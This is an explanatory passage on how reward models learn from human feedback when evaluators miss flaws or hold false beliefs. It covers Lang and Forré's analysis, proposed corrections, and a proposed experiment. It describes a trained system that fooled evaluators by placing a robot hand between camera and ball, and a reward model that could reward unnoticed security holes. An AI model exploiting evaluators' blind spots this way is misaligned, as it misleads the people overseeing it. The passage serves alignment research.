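Suppose working code is worth 4 and a security hole takes off 6. Two working programs each have a hole, but an evaluator notices only the first, and so rates the programs −2 and 4. Now take a reward model that detects both holes and assumes the evaluator did too. If it has already learned from other programs that working code is worth 4, it fits the two ratings best by scoring both programs at 1, which implies that a hole takes off only 3. A model that knows what the evaluator noticed can attribute the rating of 4 to code that seemed to have no hole. It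 correctly learns that a hole takes off 6, and scores both programs at −2.

This correction works only because the evaluator noticed one of the holes. If evaluators never notice any, their ratings contain no information about how much they would mind them. Lang and Forré show that a reward model could then give extra points for security holes and still fit every rating perfectly. They also prove that the true values can be recovered from the ratings under a general condition. In practice, evaluators must catch each kind of problem at least sometimes, but they don't have to catch every instance.

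Nobody can write down everything that evaluators care about or believe, so Lang and Forré propose using a capable AI model's internal representations instead. The simplest version applies when evaluators lack some information but understand everything they see. The reward model then trains only on what the evaluators saw, and scores the full record afterwards. In the example with the boxes, it would train on the labels and learn that the person picks the box labeled "coffee". When it is later given the boxes' actual contents, it should score coffee higher. Like the filter that stopped game characters from revealing secrets, this method works by withholding information from the model.

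It is harder to correct for evaluators who see everything but misunderstand some of it. Lang and Forré suggest telling the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. The results with simulated students give reasons to doubt both ideas, because capable models were poor at imitating weak students and some weaker models didn't make the same mistakes as real students. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they did no experiments.

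### Assumption or measured bias?

By construction, the standard formula treats people as if they knew what they were choosing between. This becomes a problem when the reward model receives information that the evaluators lacked or didn't understand. None of these studies measured how much this distorts the reward models that companies use. Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices, and Reddy and colleagues inferred rewards only from simulated users.

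Real evaluators do misjudge what they see. Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, because it looked as if the hand was holding the ball. The experiment shows that false beliefs can affect feedback, but it doesn't measure how much they distort the values a reward model learns from that feedback.

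Even if the distortion turned out to be large, it would differ from the human bias. A reward model that uses the standard formula doesn't estimate what the evaluator knew, so it makes no guesses comparable to those the bias index measures. It infers the same values that someone with a complete curse of knowledge would, but it does so because its designers left beliefs out of the formula.

An experiment could measure the distortion by randomly dividing evaluators into two groups. Both would compare the same answers, but researchers would tell only one group about the answers' hidden flaws. They would then train a separate reward model on each group's choices, giving both models full information about the flaws. If the model trained on the uninformed group penalised the flaws much less, it would be treating flaws the evaluators didn't know about as flaws they didn't mind. Some answers should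 also have flaws that both groups can see. If the two models penalised those flaws differently, something other than the missing information would be affecting the results.
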